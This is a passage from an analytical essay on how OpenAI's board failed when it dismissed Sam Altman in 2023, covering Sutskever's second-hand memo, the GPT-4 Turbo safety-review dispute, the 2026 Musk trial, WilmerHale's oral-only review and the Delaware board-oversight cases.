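Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors. When Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't sent it to Altman, Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever used a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks.

These precautions probably protected the vote, but they also left the directors without a document they could easily reread, check against other evidence or show to anyone else. The memo still survived, and by 2025 it was an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever's lawyers had a copy of the memo about Brockman, and at the deposition Musk's lawyer complained that they hadn't handed it over. Sutskever's lawyers replied that Musk's side had known about it and never asked for it.

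The memo's larger weakness was its sources. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He said he had collected them to build up a picture from many small pieces of evidence. But pieces that come through the same person are only as reliable as that person's account, and a 52-page memo can make a case look better supported than it is. OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about several of the claims one by one.

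| Subject | How Sutskever knew | What he did to check |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run | Murati told him, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive | He did not ask Lightcap |
| A lawyer's view on the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati told him | He did not ask the lawyer |
| Alleged retaliation against Murati after she gave Altman feedback | Screenshots from Murati | He did not ask Diane Yoon, who had been at meetings between the two |
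| Brockman's departure from an earlier employer | Murati told him | He did not ask Brockman |
| Conflicting plans for how the company would be run | Altman told him one thing and a colleague another | He had heard part of it himself |

Only the last of these was partly first-hand. It also most resembles what the chief executive did to Ruth and Daniel, since Altman allegedly gave two people different accounts and they found out by comparing them. But a leader who is undecided can also give two people different answers. Another complaint was about indecision rather than deceit. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting conditions set by Dario Amodei, then a senior figure at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic.

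When the lawyer asked Sutskever why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati. The memo suggested people for the directors to talk to, including the OpenAI employees Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever didn't know whether the directors ever spoke to them. By 2025 he saw second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation", and said he had learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this."

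Second-hand claims can still be true, and the independent directors also had some first-hand experience. Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to the reporter Elizabeth Lopatto's live notes from the trial. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, but it led her to think that Altman did not want to help the board oversee the company. She said the board dismissed him over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, rather than for any single cause.

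A pattern like that may be a good reason to lose confidence in a chief executive, but it is difficult to explain to outsiders in a paragraph because each incident looks minor or disputable on its own. The directors would have needed to present many incidents together, with enough evidence for each, and much of their evidence was in a memo they were keeping secret.

### The disputed clearance for GPT-4 Turbo

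One part of the memo concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that was to review models before release. In the heading for this part, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about the safety board. The model in question was GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on November 6, 2023, eleven days before the dismissal.

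Murati described what was apparently the same episode in video testimony that the court played in May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, as Harrison Dupré reports. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no. After speaking to Altman, she had gone to Kwon and found that the two men's accounts didn't match. She then made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*.

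Daniel was in a similar position when the chief executive told him that the lawyers thought the rule didn't apply. Unlike Daniel, Murati asked the lawyer. If her account is right, one conversation was enough to keep the review in place, without any open email, memo or common knowledge among the staff. She was senior enough to send the model for review on her own, so she didn't need to know what hundreds of colleagues would do.

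Murati's testimony establishes that she heard two different things, but the mismatch could have come from a lie, a misunderstanding or advice from another lawyer. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was the general counsel, the company's top lawyer, at the time. Sutskever couldn't remember Kwon's title, so it is unclear who "legal" meant. Altman would have been trying to capture the decision only if he knew that the clearance didn't exist.

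It's also unclear what Altman wanted. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether Altman had supported or opposed sending GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board, and Sutskever said he had thought he knew in 2023 but had since realised he didn't. He also didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. By Murati's account it had, but she doesn't say how thorough the review was. Toner told the court that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, so a model could have passed without much scrutiny.

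Murati's sworn testimony is better evidence than Sutskever's memo because she was describing her own conversations. But she was also the source for what he wrote, so her testimony doesn't independently corroborate the memo. A message written by Kwon at the time would do more to settle the question. Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest, but that general denial doesn't establish what he said to Murati or why.

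### How 747 employees came to sign

Around 500 employees, including several executives, signed the staff letter at the outset, and the journalist Kara Swisher posted a count of 505 on Monday. By that afternoon the total had passed 700, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported more than 730 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

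It is unclear whether the letter itself showed a running total, but employees could follow the count in the news and on social media, and they knew their colleagues could too. Early on Monday, Murati and several other employees had also each posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X, so an employee deciding whether to sign that afternoon had little need to guess what others would do.

Employees who sympathised with the directors had no such help. The board's accusation that Altman had lacked candour was common knowledge because it was on OpenAI's website. But the board had not published its evidence, and nobody could tell how many colleagues had doubts about him. According to PYMNTS, which cites The Wall Street Journal, the signatories wrote that senior leaders had tried to address the directors' concerns, and that the directors had given no evidence for their allegations. The directors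 may have had reasons to stay quiet, such as the risk that publishing the screenshots could expose Murati as their source while she was running the company.

The threshold game helps explain why support for the letter became almost unanimous, if we add a penalty for staying silent. The earlier version had none, but at OpenAI, Altman might notice who hadn't signed if he came back. Suppose an employee who didn't sign would lose 1 if Altman returned, and one who signed would lose 1 if he didn't return. Signing is then the safer choice when the chance of his return is above 50%. Microsoft had told the signatories that it would offer all of them jobs. If that halved the loss from signing a letter that failed, the threshold would fall to 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or about 33%.

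The calculation is the same for an employee who would prefer Altman to stay away, because one signature among hundreds has hardly any effect on whether he returns. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how people can end up signing a letter they don't agree with once enough others have signed. Some employees did feel pressured to sign, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider. The 97% figure is therefore good evidence of what staff were willing to do in public that Monday, but much weaker evidence of how many trusted Altman.

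Many employees had a financial reason to want the letter to succeed. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion, and that the sale was at risk if Altman didn't return. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity" were at stake, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. A former employee called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff". Wccftech reported that Microsoft's job offer was only verbal and that one employee doubted Microsoft would pay for the shares people would lose by moving.

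Others feared that the company would collapse. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and that he hadn't been worried about his own shares. Murati said at a San Francisco conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't moved quickly to bring Altman back, according to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

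This kind of fear can be self-fulfilling. A company whose value depends on its researchers is safe only as long as each of them expects the others to stay. After Monday, everyone at OpenAI knew that nearly everyone had threatened to leave. Even a director who was certain that Altman had lied then had to ask whether the company would survive his dismissal.

Murati's position was unusual because she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and then, as interim chief executive, tried to reverse his dismissal. These actions don't necessarily contradict each other. She testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", and that she had been asking him to lead clearly and not undermine her ability to do her job. Someone can give a director screenshots because she wants her boss to behave better, without wanting the board to dismiss him. If the directors took her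 evidence as a sign that she would support them, they were wrong to assume that she was willing to act against Altman because she knew about the problems.

Toner was less generous to Murati. According to the Chinese report, she testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would win and didn't realise that she would decide it. Toner may be right that a public statement from Murati would have changed the outcome. Capozza's model of coups suggests that one person in the right position can matter more than many supporters without power. But if Murati believed that the company was about to fall apart, she had reason to act as she did despite the memo's evidence.

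### Inexperience and haste

Sutskever offered a simpler explanation for the failure. He testified that the process before the dismissal was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

A good deal of evidence supports this. The directors don't seem to have interviewed the people named in the memo, and Sutskever recalled no discussion of doing so. They chose an interim chief executive who wanted her predecessor back, and had to replace her within days. Her replacement, Emmett Shear, said the process that led to Altman's departure had "seriously damaged our trust" and promised to investigate it. Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. This was a serious misjudgment, and a few careful conversations with senior staff might have corrected it.

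Some caution about his explanation is still sensible. He gave it in answer to OpenAI's lawyer, long after he had changed sides. His financial interest in OpenAI had grown since he left in 2024, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him a reason to go easy on OpenAI, but he confirmed that the memo's accusation against Altman had been his view at the time.

The board also hurried because every interview risked alerting Altman, a risk that a more experienced board would have faced too. In his deposition, Sutskever discussed six colleagues who might have confirmed or contradicted parts of the memo. If each interview had a 10% chance of getting back to Altman, the chance that at least one of the six would was 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If Sutskever was right that Altman could have stopped the discussions, the board might have lost its chance to use the memo by checking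 it properly.

That argument covers only the period before the vote. By Friday evening, Altman knew that the board had dismissed him, so the directors no longer needed to hide their discussions from him. They could have started interviews that night, or given staff two or three verified examples that identified nobody. Inexperience explains their failure to do so better than secrecy does.

Better evidence probably wouldn't have been enough, though. Sutskever and Murati knew more about the contents of the memo than any other employee, and both ended up working to bring Altman back. The employee who thought Altman wasn't the best chief executive didn't need persuading about his faults either. These people lacked a reason to believe OpenAI would survive without him.

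A more experienced board might have found a successor who wanted the job, promised that the share sale would go ahead, and spoken to Microsoft before announcing anything. Each step would have given employees a reason to expect their colleagues to stay. The board's inexperience and the lack of common knowledge therefore partly overlap as explanations, because much of what the directors failed to do would have shaped what everyone else believed on Monday.

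### The trial and the older notes

The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk claimed that Altman and OpenAI had betrayed the purpose of a charity by turning it into a profit-making business. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how his lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Murati testified that Altman had not always been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, had undermined her, and had set executives against each other. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo.

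Under cross-examination, Altman said he believed he was trustworthy. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He also acknowledged having heard that business associates called him a liar. Altman conceded very little with these answers, since almost anybody would have to say the same under oath.

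Altman said that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI. He testified that the founders had started it partly because they thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans. Altman said that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Sutskever also testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake had felt aggressive to him. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports.

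Sutskever and others at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, compiled private memos about Altman, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026, shortly before the trial. The reporters called the material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Some directors had seen the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with such an important role. The reporters spoke to Altman on the record several times, and Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman* notes that he often couldn't remember the events in question.

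Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, three years before Sutskever wrote to the directors. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, according to which Amodei and his sister Daniela, who left with him, later described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". If Amodei's notes and Sutskever's memo are based on different incidents that each man witnessed, they support each other better than two sets of screenshots from one person would. An information escrow is meant to bring together complaints of this kind while people can still act on them. The public learned about Amodei's notes more than five years after he left.

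These people's current jobs may also bias what they say about Altman. Amodei runs Anthropic, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence and Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, so all three lead companies that compete with OpenAI for researchers and money. But Nolan quotes Sutskever and Murati, from another of Hao's articles, expressing doubts about Altman leading OpenAI to artificial general intelligence in 2023, before they became competitors. Both were OpenAI executives that year and would have become richer if the company succeeded.

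### A verdict about a deadline

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California limited what the jury could hear about the dismissal. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, excluded a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's removal as hearsay because none of the proposed witnesses had written it, but allowed questions to Toner about an article she had written with McCauley. Like Sutskever by the end of his deposition, the judge preferred accounts from people who could be questioned about them. She also excluded the findings of WilmerHale, the law firm that had investigated the dismissal for OpenAI, to avoid a separate small trial about that investigation. She allowed evidence about xAI because Musk's credibility and financial incentives were at issue.

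On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury was advisory, so the judge made the final decision. She agreed with the jurors, saying that substantial evidence supported their finding. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the time limit was three years and that the court dismissed both of Musk's claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as untimely.

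OpenAI clearly won the case. Musk had wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, the company's conversion into a for-profit business undone, and up to $150 billion paid to its nonprofit parent. He got none of it. But the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, nor did it rule on OpenAI's defence. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued that it had needed a profit-making structure to pay for advanced AI and that Musk had himself supported commercial structures while he was involved.

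The verdict also did not settle whether Altman had lied to his executives or his board. Musk sued in 2024 and the time limit was three years, so the jurors' decision depended on events up to 2021, and they did not need to consider what happened in 2023. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Even if Musk won the appeal, the courts would return to his claims about the charity and might never have to decide what Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo.

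## Board minutes and written reports: the WilmerHale review and the Delaware oversight cases

Two years before the trial, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI. The firm could read the company's documents and interview its executives, which the old board had hardly done. The public has seen only a short summary of the firm's conclusions, and it seems the firm never wrote a full report.

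### What OpenAI published in March 2024

The directors who had dismissed Altman demanded the investigation as a condition of leaving, according to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview on The Verge's podcast Decoder with one of the New Yorker's two reporters. Two new directors oversaw it, Bret Taylor, who chaired the board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, as Altman and Taylor told staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Neither had voted on the dismissal, so they had no earlier decision to defend. But both had joined under the deal that brought Altman back, and a damning finding would have reopened that deal and perhaps restarted the staff revolt.

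Taylor and Summers hired WilmerHale on December 8, 2023, and OpenAI announced the results on March 8, 2024. The lawyers had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, their advisers, executives and other witnesses. They found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to his dismissal, and that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. They also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but had rushed, had not made a full inquiry, and had given Altman no chance to respond. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

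That last phrase is weaker than it may sound. A board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive without having to do so. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, took the review to mean that the board should not have fired him, but the wording fits just as well with a finding that the directors could reasonably have fired him or kept him. Gerut also noted that the summary didn't explain what caused the loss of trust.

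WilmerHale found that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal, and Taylor repeated this to reporters, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). This doesn't settle the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, because a director could have been unworried about the model and still lost trust in Altman for giving a false account of what the lawyers had said about its review. The summary mentions no specific incident, so outsiders can't tell whether WilmerHale asked Murati and Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo incident, or what they answered.

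In April 2026, Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that there was no written report. Farrow said in the Decoder interview that they had confirmed that WilmerHale gave its findings only in oral briefings, and that the only thing released was a press release of about 800 words. He contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports hundreds of pages long. Many people had assumed that a longer document existed. OODA Loop reported in 2024 that the lawyers had submitted a report, and PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026) referred to a report that OpenAI had not made public.

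Other evidence is consistent with this account. In its own summary, OpenAI mentions several briefings to the committee but no report. When Musk asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to exclude the review from his trial, the disputed exhibits were, according to the court, draft board resolutions, the press release, emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. The exhibits are weaker support, since OpenAI might have withheld a report as confidential legal advice.

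### The case for briefings

The review was much more thorough than the old board's inquiry. WilmerHale's clients also had a fairly narrow question to answer, whether Altman should stay. Two directors who had spent three months hearing from the lawyers could answer that without a written report. Delaware law doesn't require one, and it protects directors who rely in good faith on a carefully chosen expert's advice, even if the advice is only spoken.

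Writing the findings down also carried a legal risk. Attorney–client privilege generally lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from an opponent in a lawsuit, but the company can lose that protection if it shares a report too widely or relies on it in court. Musk had filed his first lawsuit against OpenAI eight days before the announcement. Lawyers often advise companies in this position to receive reports orally. Witnesses may also speak more freely if they don't expect their statements to become public.

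These are reasonable arguments against publishing a report, but weaker arguments against writing one. The committee could have kept a report confidential and shown it to directors under the same privilege that covered the briefings. There would still have been some risk of a leak or a court order. OpenAI avoided that risk by not writing a report, but this left everyone who needed the findings later without one.

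### What people lose when findings stay oral

Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined OpenAI's board on the day it announced the review's results. A director who arrives after an investigation has to rely on the memories of colleagues, who may later leave. Summers left the board in November 2025, so Taylor was the only remaining director who had overseen the review. A later director could ask WilmerHale to reconstruct its reasoning from its notes, but would have to know there was something to ask about. The notes may also record what each witness said but not whom the lawyers believed.

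Suppose that in 2027 an executive tells the board that the chief executive has misreported a lawyer's advice. If a written report had found a similar accusation from 2023 to be true, the directors would know that this was the second such complaint. If the report had found a misunderstanding, they would have reason to treat the new complaint with caution. Without a written report, they would treat it as an isolated incident. An oral finding can therefore make it harder to notice a pattern, and the independent directors had said that they dismissed Altman because of a pattern.

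OpenAI's staff learned from the announcement that the board had "full confidence" in Altman, and each knew that everyone else had learned it too. They did not learn whether any of their colleagues' accusations were true. An employee with doubts about Altman now had good reason to expect less support than before.

Regulators and courts can repeat an investigation, but they start late. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, witnesses were recalling events from two years earlier. OpenAI's documents still existed, and Eslinger (2025), in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*, reports that a judge ordered the company to give Musk those related to Altman's dismissal. But Musk's lawyers couldn't learn from them how WilmerHale had assessed the evidence, such as which witnesses it had found credible.

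Musk also objected that OpenAI wanted to show the jury a one-sided summary while limiting scrutiny of the review's scope and independence, according to PYMNTS. Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded the findings and barred OpenAI's witnesses from saying that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation on which the company relied. They could say only that the company had consulted lawyers. OpenAI therefore couldn't use the three-month review it had paid for to defend its decision. A written report might not have reached the jury either, because the judge also excluded the attorneys general's documents when nobody from their offices was due to testify.

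Oral testimony is a poor substitute for written records when a company has to account for itself later. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reports that in the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI, a magistrate judge found in March 2026 that the witness OpenAI chose to speak for it had not prepared properly, and that the pattern of objections had frustrated the questioning.

### The duty of oversight

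Delaware's courts have developed rules under which a missing record can count against directors. The rules began with a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The judge, William Allen, approved a modest settlement and explained when directors could be personally liable for wrongdoing they had neither ordered nor known about.

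The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in 2006. Directors breach their duty if they make no effort to set up a system for bringing serious problems to their attention, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it provides. A badly working system isn't a breach unless the directors acted in bad faith. Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* explains that an utter failure to attempt oversight counts as bad faith and breaches the duty of loyalty. Companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

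Shareholders usually bring these claims on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Because the board normally decides whether the company sues anyone, the shareholders first have to show that the directors can't judge the matter fairly, for instance because most of them would probably be liable. They must show this with specific facts, before they can question anyone under oath. Board minutes are one of the few places to find such facts.

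### Blue Bell: three deaths and silent minutes

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made only ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria. Three customers died in an outbreak that became public in 2015. The company recalled all its products, closed its factories for months, and survived only through rescue financing that greatly diluted its shareholders, according to Mondaq. One of those shareholders, Jack Marchand, used his inspection rights to obtain company records, including board minutes, and then sued the managers and directors.

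Inspectors and the company's own tests had found worsening problems in the years before the deaths. Marchand's complaint described what the directors' records lacked:

- The board had no committee for food safety.
- No procedure required managers to tell the board about food-safety problems.
- The board had no schedule for considering such risks, and its minutes, as the law firm Troutman notes, showed no regular discussion of them.
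- Managers had passed on some favourable information, but nothing in the minutes suggested that they had shared the alarming reports.

The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. According to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Allows Caremark*, Blue Bell had safety manuals, inspections and managers who reported to the board on operations, so the court thought Marchand was really complaining about how well the system worked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in June 2019. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) reasoned that a company selling one food could hardly have a more important legal obligation than making it safe to eat. If its board had made any effort to monitor food safety, the minutes should have contained some trace of it. They didn't, so the court could infer at this stage that the directors had made no effort, and that this was bad faith.

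Blue Bell had complied with much of what food regulators required, but the judges held that this didn't show the directors were monitoring anything. An AI company could be in a similar position if its engineers test every model and publish the results but its board never asks to see them.

The case settled before trial in 2020 for $60 million, so no court finally decided whether the directors had failed in their duty.

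### Boeing: hundreds of thousands of pages

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Before suing, shareholders used their inspection rights to obtain more than 44,000 documents from Boeing, totaling over 630,000 pages. They found no sign in these documents that the board had regularly discussed aircraft safety before the first crash.

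In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed both kinds of oversight claim to go ahead. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) summarises the claims as a failure to set up any safety oversight before the Lion Air crash and a failure to respond to warnings after it. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and management's reports to the board dealt mainly with production and business matters. The directors first discussed the Lion Air crash more than three weeks after it happened, on an optional call.

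Zurn relied on emails as well as minutes. Public statements about how promptly the board had acted didn't match the documents, and she treated the mismatch as a sign that directors knew what they should have done. If the only evidence had been thin minutes, the directors might have argued that they had discussed safety informally, but the emails made that much harder to believe.

Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes that the judge dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. The case against the directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, so again there was no trial. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and to set up an ombudsperson programme for staff with safety concerns.

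### How much silence in the minutes proves

A short calculation can show when the courts' inference is sound. Suppose there is an even chance that a board discussed safety at a particular meeting, and that its secretary notes such a discussion 90% of the time. If the minutes don't mention safety, the chance that the board discussed it is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

If the secretary writes sparse minutes and would note a safety discussion only 40% of the time, the chance that the board discussed safety is still about 38%, so one silent set of minutes is weak evidence. If the board discussed safety at either all of four meetings or none, four silent sets from the same secretary reduce the chance that it did to about 11%, assuming each omission is independent. The years of silence at Blue Bell were therefore much stronger evidence than a gap at one meeting would have been. If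 the secretary has a policy of never writing about safety, the omissions are not independent, and more minutes add no evidence.

These cases are less useful against the kind of capture that Ruth and Daniel faced. Their company had a safety committee with its own secretary, so its directors had made some effort at oversight. The chief executive lied to people below the board. Unless a warning had reached the directors, they would probably have a good defence, and a Caremark suit against them would not hold the chief executive liable. The duty gives directors a strong reason to ask regular questions about safety and keep evidence that they did. It is of limited use when the person answering cannot be trusted, so the related duty of officers to report red flags could matter more to someone in Ruth's position.

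### The right to inspect records

Marchand and the Boeing shareholders got their documents through Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. A shareholder sends the company a written demand under oath and states a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. If the company refuses, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order an inspection. The shareholder has to show only a credible basis for thinking something may have gone wrong, though suspicion alone isn't enough.

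The old statute didn't define "books and records", so judges decided case by case how much shareholders could inspect. In 2019, after a shareholder in the data company Palantir asked for emails, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a company that did important business by email couldn't limit the inspection to formal documents. A company could usually refuse to hand over its directors' emails if it had good minutes, but otherwise it risked having to produce them.

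Delaware's legislature narrowed the right in March 2025. It now works roughly as follows.

| What the shareholder wants | What the shareholder must show |
|---|---|
| Core records: the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to directors for decisions they took, recent financial statements and a few others | A proper purpose, described in reasonable detail, to which the records specifically relate |
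| A substitute for core records that the company should have but doesn't, such as missing minutes | That the substitute is the functional equivalent of the missing record, and is necessary and essential to the purpose |
| Any other specific record, such as an email between two executives | A compelling need, and clear and convincing evidence that the record is necessary and essential |

Marchand could probably still bring his case under the new rules, because it rested on minutes. The Boeing shareholders would get far fewer records at first. A shareholder investigating the GPT-4 Turbo episode would have an even harder time. The conversations Murati described were between executives, so they wouldn't appear in the minutes unless somebody had raised them with the board. To get a message from Kwon, the shareholder would have to identify it and prove it was essential, probably without having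 seen it.

The rule on missing minutes preserves part of the Palantir decision. If a board meets and keeps no minutes, the court can order the company to produce an equivalent record, perhaps an email in which a director told colleagues what they had agreed. A board therefore gains less by not keeping minutes. But the court can order the company to produce only records that exist, and after a purely oral briefing the only record may be a line stating that the briefing took place.

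### Who could use these rights against an AI company

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so in principle their shareholders can use section 220. Blue Bell was privately held, and Foley & Lardner concludes from the case that private companies' boards have the same duty of oversight as those of public companies. However, private companies often ask investors and employees to give up their inspection rights when they receive shares. The largest investors can negotiate for information instead, but they may not want to embarrass a chief executive they support.

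Directors have a much stronger right to examine the company's records. They can do so for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and don't need evidence of wrongdoing first. A director who had heard about the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo in October 2023 could have asked for the legal advice and the safety board's file. But the request would have gone through OpenAI's staff, which carried the same risk of alerting Altman as interviewing one of his colleagues. A board could reduce that risk by having its own secretary or lawyer, outside the chief executive's control, who can pull files without explaining why.

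A charity such as the OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so state attorneys general do much of the oversight that shareholders would otherwise do. They supervise charitable assets on the public's behalf, and California's can compel a charity to produce records and its officers to answer questions. These powers don't come from section 220, so the 2025 limits don't affect them. An attorney general also doesn't have to buy shares or show that the board is conflicted. But an office that oversees many thousands of charities needs a reason to single out this one and ask for a particular set of minutes.

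Most employees have no right to inspect anything. Ruth couldn't demand the committee's minutes to find out whether it had really waived its review.

### Do legal risks make people write less?

People who know that a court may one day read their words can choose not to write them down, which weakens all these rights. A company that keeps full and frank records may be easier to sue than one that keeps almost none. If so, each new right of inspection leads companies to record slightly less.

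Google is the best-documented example. In March 2023, Judge James Donato found that it had failed to preserve employees' chat messages during antitrust litigation over its app store. Google deleted private chats after 24 hours unless an employee changed the setting, and it left that choice even to employees whose messages it had a legal duty to keep. Some employees deliberately moved sensitive conversations into chats that would be deleted. Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve evidence. In 2024, another judge, Amit Mehta, criticised how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail, including by training employees to avoid words that might interest competition authorities.

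Greg Brockman of OpenAI kept a personal journal, which came to light in Musk's lawsuit. In March 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce it in the copyright litigation as well, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The journal may be valuable evidence because he wrote it for himself, but the order gave any executive who read about it a new reason not to keep one.

People can also respond by writing more, in a form that protects them. After the Boeing decision, the law firm Weil Gotshal stressed documenting safety oversight so that the company could produce the documents to shareholders, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021). Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) similarly advised boards to make sure that both their efforts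 and their records reflect the priority of such risks. This is sound advice for an attentive board, but an inattentive one could have its secretary write "the board discussed safety" every quarter. A future plaintiff like Marchand would then find an entry for every meeting and have a much weaker case, even if the directors had learned nothing.

Courts have some ways to respond to deleted records. Google's deletions contributed to its defeat by Epic Games in December 2023, after the judge told jurors they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google. Judge Mehta imposed no penalty for the missing chats in his case, but Google still lost on the main question because enough other evidence had survived. Large organisations find it hard to do complicated work without leaving traces, and this is especially true of AI development, where hundreds of people need to know which model they are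 testing and what the last test found.

Penalties for deleting records, however, don't require anyone to create them. The duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and it would not have required WilmerHale to write a report. Under Delaware's approach, though, a board that wrote nothing about a vital risk may have to explain why, which gives honest directors a reason to keep minutes. The 2025 amendment gives them another, because a company with proper minutes has a better chance of keeping its emails private.

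The objection is therefore strongest for candid opinions, personal notes and accusations against powerful people, and weaker for test results and formal decisions, which companies need for their work. But whether an executive takes control often depends on what one person told another, which is the kind of thing people are most reluctant to write down.

Instead of a full transcript, a company can ask for minutes that list which documents the directors read, who briefed them, what they asked and who disagreed. Such minutes are harder to fake than a sentence saying that a discussion took place, because other people can check them against the documents and their own memories. They also contain few of the stray remarks that lawyers worry about. An investigator could similarly write two confidential pages setting out each allegation, the evidence for it and a conclusion. The entry on GPT-4 Turbo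 might need only one line stating whether OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the safety board, had not cleared it, or could no longer establish what they had said.

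## Enron and Theranos: internal warnings and outside regulators

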